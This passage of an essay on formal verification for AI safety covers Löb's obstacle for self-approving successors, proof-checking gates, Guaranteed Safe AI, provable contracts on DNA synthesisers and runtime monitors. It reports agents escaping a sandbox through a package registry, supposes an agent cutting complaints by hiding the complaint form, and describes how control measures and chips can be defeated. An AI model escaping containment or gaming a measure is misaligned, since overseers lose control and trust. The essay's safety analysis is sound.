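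Such a proof is more useful when it is about a program. The Lean checkers con-leche and con-ron have correctness proofs, so a user can rely on the consistency of set theory instead of trusting each checker's design. Mathematicians have studied that assumption for about a century, and many other proofs share it.

Kang and Kim also show that a proof of a safety property can be trusted as long as the theory it uses is consistent. Suppose a theory T proves that a program never deletes an outside file, but the program deletes one at step 4,012. Writing out those 4,012 steps gives a proof in T that the deletion happens, so T is inconsistent. A consistent theory can therefore never prove a false claim of this kind, even if some of its other theorems are false.

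A consistent theory can prove a false liveness property. If T is a consistent theory to which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies, then adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" produces another consistent theory. The new theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in T will eventually find one, but the program will search forever.

Some program also has to check the proof that con-leche is correct. If con-leche does this itself, the result means little, because a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Kang and Kim suggest rechecking proofs with an independent program, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. Trust in the proof therefore ultimately rests on axioms that people accept without proof, and on programs and machines they have inspected and tested.

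### Certifying a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that could approve building another agent much like itself, which could then approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose the cleaning assistant deletes a file only after proving in T that the deletion is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. It can't work out every deletion the faster version will make, but it knows that T will have proved each one safe. To approve the replacement, it therefore has to prove for every file that

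□(deleting this file is safe) → deleting this file is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every deletion is safe, including deleting the thesis. If T is reliable, the assistant can't approve a successor on these grounds, even though the successor reasons exactly as the assistant does.

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁. An assistant that reasons in T₂ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₀. But each version can prove less than the one before, and the first theory the designer chooses limits how many successors can follow.

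Another solution, called *parametric polymorphism*, lets every version use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified whole number κ, and an agent may conclude about κ − 1 whatever the theory proves about κ. If the successor will act only on a proof that the next κ steps are safe, the current version can conclude that κ − 1 of them are. Adding its own next step brings the total back to κ. However, no version proves safety for all time, which a universal safety claim requires.

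Too much trust in successors can also cause failures. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later described a *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent puts off a task because it can prove that its successor will do it. Each successor reasons the same way, so every version proves that the task will get done and none of them does it. Together they violate the liveness property that the task eventually gets done, even though no version violates a safety property.

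In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed using probability instead of proof. Their *logical induction* algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. In the long run, it assigns a high probability to the consistency of the theory it works in, and its current probabilities largely match its estimates of its later ones. However, the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, its guarantees hold only in the limit, and assigning a high probability to consistency doesn't certify it.

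### Checking each action instead

The obstacle arises when an agent tries to approve all of its successor's actions in advance, knowing only that the successor will have proved them safe. The agent could instead require the successor to send a proof with each proposed deletion, and a small checker would permit the deletion only if the proof was valid. This is proof-carrying code applied to single actions. T doesn't have to prove anything about its own reliability, because the submitted proof already establishes that the deletion is safe.

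The successor can be much better at finding proofs than the agent that built it, but it can't use axioms that the checker doesn't accept. It also must not be able to alter the checker, and it can't take even a safe action until it has found a proof. T still can't prove in advance that every deletion the checker will permit is safe. The people who install the checker have to assume that T is reliable about such claims. If "safe" means that some bad event never follows, assuming that T is consistent is enough.

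An agent can sometimes approve a successor in advance. If the successor can delete files only through the gate described earlier, the gate's invariant proof covers it, as it does any agent behind the gate. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the proof uses the results of the gate's tests, not the fact that T has proved something. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for agents that rely on their successors' judgment, but much less so for agents whose successors must work behind a gate.

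### What carries over to language models

Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to theories with exact axioms and rules. A language model has neither, its answers can contradict one another, and no definite set of statements counts as what it proves. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a model from outputting "everything I output is true", which it can easily do, but that output is no evidence that the model is reliable. The argument from Gödel's theorem that a language model can't check its own work is therefore only an analogy. The good reasons not to rely on a model's judgment of itself come from tests. For example, Ray found that a false note about prior approval made most of the models he tested miss more violations.

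The theorems apply directly when a language model writes proofs in Lean, because they limit what anyone can prove in Lean. They also apply to an agent designed to act only on formal proofs. The guarantee for greatest common divisors covers language models too, since it holds for any system that submits a proof to the verifier.

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, argues from computational complexity instead. The question is whether an AI system can verify that it has correctly interpreted its rules. In Young's simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations:

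| Term | One meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Do what users ask | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | State no falsehoods | Also correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Share no data | Record no conversations |

Doing what users ask is incompatible with recording no conversations, because the system needs the conversation history. Correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests, because a correction may go against what a user asked for. The problem is whether any combination of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

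Young proves that this problem is NP-complete. The proof is correct, but the problem is essentially 3SAT with "true" and "false" renamed as two meanings. Solving it shows whether the rules have a consistent interpretation, not whether the system has understood what people meant. In the example, five of the eight combinations of meanings are consistent, and both meanings of every term appear among them. The self-reference doesn't add to the difficulty, since the problem would be just as hard if the rules belonged to another system. The example is an easy case because each constraint involves only two terms, and fast algorithms exist for such problems however many terms there are.

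Contrary to what Young infers, a system that responds quickly to a complex question about its rules could have verified its interpretation completely, because a particular set of rules may be much easier than the worst case. A developer could also find a consistent interpretation once, before deployment, so that the system only has to check it against each constraint, which Young's own proof shows is quick. Young's comparison of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) to the hard cases of this problem is only an analogy. Nobody has shown that models follow their rules by solving such a problem, and a model can misread a rule that has only one possible meaning.

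In another paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young recommends hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. The case for these limits doesn't depend on the complexity result, because they don't require the machine to understand its rules.

For future work, Young suggests checking whether all consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety, which is closer to what people need. If they don't agree, Young writes, the system should stop or ask a person. Two consistent interpretations that disagree on such a term form a short certificate that the rules are ambiguous, which a simple program can check.

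## What a safety proof assumes about the world

A gate can restrain an agent that nobody trusts, but only if its rules are the right ones and the machine around it works as its designers think. The same is true of any proof about a deployed system. Kang and Kim give four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees a safe deployment:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The theory in which the proof is written is consistent.
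3. The definitions capture what people mean by safety.
4. The model in the proof matches the deployed system.

The proof assumes these conditions without establishing any of them. Earlier sections covered the checker and the theory, which every proof in mathematics also relies on. The definitions and the model are harder to get right, because they concern what people want and how the world behaves.

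The fourth condition failed in the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, mentioned in the section on gates. The company's testers treated the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, as a channel for fetching software. But the agents could also make the deployed registry send requests to other servers, which is how they got out. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the environment as the testers understood it would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

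### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for dealing with this is to put the relevant part of the world into the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
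- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and let m be the world model. The specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, for example the probability, according to m, that the cleaning assistant never deletes an outside file. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as 0.999999 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to have a say in choosing that range.

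For each state and action, m can give a set of probability distributions over what happens next. This matters most for people, whom nobody can predict accurately. The model can instead list everything a person might do, and the verifier must then prove safety for every item. Suppose a delivery robot needs half a second to stop, and the model allows pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The robot must keep at least 1.5 metres away from them, plus its own stopping distance. Someone who sprints at 8 metres per second breaks the assumption. If the model allows any speed, no distance is enough, so no robot can be proved safe.

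Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weakest level | Some levels in between | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a trained simulator nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to follow from the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
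| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that an AI system interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic in which neural networks recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 4: automated search for failures; 8: a search that measures how much it has left uncovered | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

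The sorting program from the section on translation has a level 5 world model, since whether a list is in order doesn't depend on any fact about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure, is enough if the verifier produces a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the checker. A system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

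Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. This is the same as Kang and Kim's fourth condition. The proposal puts this assumption in a document that regulators and outside experts can read and dispute. That is better than leaving it unstated, but someone still has to check whether the document is accurate.

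### A definition of harm

To prove that a system never does harm, one needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. It uses a causal model, which is a set of equations that predict what would have happened if some event had gone differently. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a *default* utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if

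- the actual outcome is worse than the default, and
- a different event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose losing a thesis has utility 0.2, keeping it has utility 0.9, and the default utility is 0.9. If the cleaning assistant deletes the only copy, the deletion is harm because the outcome is below the default and the user would have kept the thesis if the assistant had left it alone.

Now suppose the disk fails overnight and the assistant had made no backup. A backup would have saved the thesis, so whether the omission counts as harm depends on the default. If the user pays for nightly backups, the default is presumably 0.9 and the omission is harm. If nobody expected a backup, one could argue for a default of 0.2, and then the omission isn't harm. The definition expresses this disagreement as a number, but someone still has to choose the number and decide whose interests the utilities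 measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from a usable specification. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a world model that predicts what each reader will do with the advice. If the rule forbids only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking it once an agent optimises for that measure. For example, the agent might reduce complaints by making the complaint form harder to find.

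Some systems are easier to specify as a whole than in parts. An engineer can state that a self-driving car and a pedestrian must never occupy the same space, even though nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. This works for collisions but not for bad advice, because contact between two bodies is a physical event.

### A DNA synthesiser with a list of forbidden sequences

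Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) put more weight on hardware in *Provably safe systems*. They want dangerous machines, from drones to the chips that run AI, to block any action that violates a formal rule. They call the secure hardware that enforces such a rule a *provable contract*. In their main example, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus, and contracts stop them at several stages. The design software rejects the virus, the DNA synthesiser won't run without a proof of safety, and the drones won't take off.

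A narrower version appears among the tasks that Dalrymple and colleagues consider feasible soon, namely a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose the machine receives each order as a string of the letters A, C, G and T and stores a list L of forbidden strings. A small controller compares the order with the list at every position and passes it to the chemical part of the machine only if it finds no match. The theorem to prove is:

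for every order s, if the controller releases s, then no string in L occurs in s.

If the list contains only GATTACA, the controller blocks CCGATTACATT and releases CCGATTACCTT. The proof uses the loop invariant that no forbidden string starts at any position checked so far. AI systems now routinely write harder proofs than this.

The people who worry about such machines want to know that this one can't produce a dangerous pathogen. To get from the theorem to that claim, one has to assume several other things:

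| Where the assumption enters | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The list | Every dangerous sequence contains a string in L |
| The list | The copy of L in the machine is the approved one |
| Physics | The chip carries out the controller's program as the proof describes |
| Physics | Nothing except the controller can start the chemical part |
| Physics | The chemical part makes the sequence that the controller released |
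| Sensors | The machine can tell whether its supplies are correct and whether anyone has opened it |
| The world outside | Nobody makes the pathogen from permitted pieces or on another machine |

The first assumption is the weakest because a slightly altered sequence may be as dangerous as the original, and biologists can't always tell from its letters whether it is. The owner could replace the list of forbidden sequences with a list of permitted ones, each signed by a regulator, and provable contracts can check those signatures. Safety would then depend on the regulator's judgment and on nobody stealing the signing key, rather than on a complete list of dangers.

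Tegmark and Omohundro propose using sensors to measure temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and erasing the machine's secret keys if the readings suggest tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could then disable the machine by triggering the sensors. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but list this as an open problem.

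### Can anyone model people and biology?

Critics of these proposals doubt that the method can extend from lists of strings to the harms people fear most. They argue that we don't have complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology from which a computer could derive what a new virus will do to a person. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

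Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it has enough detail for the specification in question, and that it can include estimates of its uncertainty. The objection doesn't apply to the synthesiser with a fixed list, which needs no model of the body, but only because people have already decided which sequences are dangerous.

They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must therefore be possible. I don't think this follows. To cause harm, the system needs to predict only one sequence of events that leads to it, while a safety proof has to cover every sequence. The system's world model can also be unreadable and wrong about most things, as long as it is right about the plan.

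Finally, they reply that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true and a good reason to write such models, but it doesn't show that any of them will be accurate enough to support a guarantee.

Engineers have made great progress with incomplete models. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. However, bridge-building rules assume that the builder wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a weakness that the rules don't cover. An AI system that searches for designs that barely satisfy a set of rules may find such weaknesses without intending to.

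*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can forbid the system from leaving those conditions. This seems right, since nobody expects a new theory of gravity to affect a DNA synthesiser. The difficulty is deriving anything about viruses or people from existing theories.

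### Measurements that can't be complete

Dalrymple and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because predictions also depend on the starting conditions. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells are like, which the laws of physics don't specify. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow for the uncertainty. Critics answer that collecting the data is often the most difficult and expensive part of modelling. In 2024, after years of work, researchers published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, and it took up 1.4 petabytes.

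A proof doesn't always need exact measurements, though. Take a weight of mass M on a spring of stiffness k, with no friction. If x is its distance from the resting position and v its speed, its energy

E = ½Mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of the resting position. Nobody has to know where it started or simulate its motion. Constant energy works as an invariant here, and a single upper limit replaces all the measurements.

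Engineers can build such limits into machines, for example by giving a robot arm a motor too weak to injure anyone. But they can't redesign the people who use a chatbot, and nobody knows of a quantity comparable to a motor's strength that limits what a conversation can lead to.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

A buyer who receives a synthesiser and a valid proof still has to check that the proof describes that particular machine. The manufacturer may have made a mistake, or someone may have altered the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that uses a capacitor hidden in a chip. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, and once it is full, it gives the attacker access to the system. A proof about the chip's intended design would be correct but would not rule out this attack, because the capacitor is not part of that design.

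One proposal is to build secure systems in layers, starting with simple components such as sensors and processors, each with its own proof, and to control how every part is manufactured and later handled. It also calls for research into chips that are easier to inspect. The critics conclude that any guarantee about a physical machine will need thorough and repeated inspection, and the proposal is largely consistent with that conclusion.

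Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. The cryptographic proof described in the previous section would show which model ran, but it wouldn't cover the other programs and permissions on the company's computers.

Tegmark and Omohundro also give a general argument that safety requires proof. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems, states that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI system may find a way to do so.

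If a finite machine is safe and completely described, a proof of its safety exists, because a list of its reachable states would be one. A machine acting in the world can be safe without such a proof, because the proof would depend on assumptions about the world. For example, if the axioms allow pedestrians to run at 50 metres per second, there may be no proof that a delivery robot avoids them, although no real pedestrian can run that fast. The lack of a proof then shows only that the assumptions permit a collision.

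### Small examples and large promises

The critics' remaining complaint is that the examples that look achievable are much more modest than the promises. Dalrymple and colleagues give both a modest and an ambitious version of the DNA synthesiser example. The modest version is a machine that can't make certain listed pathogens. The ambitious one is an AI "bioengineering agent" that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Both sides can be right, because critics have mostly attacked the agent and supporters have mostly defended the machine.

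The same paper's other examples vary just as widely. The specification for translating a program from C into Rust is fairly clear. Both versions must do the same thing, and the Rust version must lack certain kinds of security flaw. A household robot must ensure that no harm comes to people, and a "climate agent" must stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. The last two goals are written in English, and nobody has turned them into formulas.

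Even for software, it is much easier to specify a program's own behavior than its effects on everything else. One can prove that a program sends only well-formed requests to other computers, but proving that none of those requests triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of that database, including the bug. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position with their package registry.

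Supporters answer that the small examples are worth having anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place, stop after a certain date or have a remote off switch. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a chip that runs only while it receives a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut it down by withholding them. Each would reduce some risks even if nobody ever defines harm, and each can be specified in one sentence. Each also depends on assumptions like those in the table above. For example, a chip that works only in one country needs a trustworthy way to determine where it is.

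### What people have built

Engineers have written world models by hand where they know or control the operating conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as examples. The resulting proofs guarantee less than safe travel. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for instance, used formal verification to check for logical faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification didn't cover the physical process of landing or the possibility of a defective transistor.

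The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop all three components. The verifier has advanced fastest since then, mostly through work outside the programme. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro had to argue that AI would soon find proofs that people couldn't, and by late 2026 AI systems had written Lean proofs millions of lines long. There is no kernel to check world models and specifications, so an AI system can't get better at writing them by retrying until a program accepts the result. Nobody has yet produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI agent.

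### How to state the guarantee

A safety proof shows that if the world behaves as the model describes, the system never violates the specification. Within the model, this holds for every input and all future time. The proof does not establish that the model describes the world correctly.

One can also try to put a number on the doubt. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it should then do so in the real world with probability at least

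(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Strictly, ε has to limit the chance of a model error at each step, given no earlier errors. Suppose an agent acts once a second and ε is one in a million. The formula gives a bound of about 92 per cent for a day, 7 per cent for 30 days and almost nothing for a year. The low figures mean that the proof guarantees very little over those periods, not that the agent will probably do harm, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident. For any fixed ε above zero, the bound falls towards zero as n grows, so it can support a claim about all future time only if the model's errors become rarer fast enough.

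Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This keeps n small for each proof, but it makes a year of operation safer only if people use the pauses to correct the model.

ε is itself hard to estimate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate under the same conditions is probably less than one in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of such a record. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. They also note that conditions may change, since other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. An agent that searches for unusual plans may likewise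 reach situations where the model is wrong much more often than it was in tests.

A third option is to check the assumptions while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two differ, a simpler backup system takes over. The backup should have a more modest goal, such as bringing a car safely to a stop, and rely on weaker assumptions.

The vehicle example from the section on gates shows what this requires. The vehicle was travelling at 3 metres per second, 5 metres from a barrier, and could lose 1 metre per second of speed each second, so it needed 3 metres to stop. Suppose the road is slippery and it loses only half as much speed. After one second, a monitor detects that the vehicle is doing 2.5 metres per second instead of 2. By then 2.5 metres remain and the vehicle needs 5 to stop, so it hits the barrier even though the monitor worked perfectly.

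To prevent this, the main controller has to leave enough room for the backup to succeed even if the road is slippery. At 3 metres per second, it has to leave 7.5 metres instead of 3. The designers can then prove that the vehicle stops in time on any road where it slows by at least half a metre per second each second. On ice it may slow less, and the proof doesn't cover that.

A monitor also detects only what its sensors measure, and the backup needs a safe state to move to, such as stopping at the side of the road for a car. No backup can undo an email that an agent has already sent or a file it has already published, so the monitor has to detect the problem before the agent acts.
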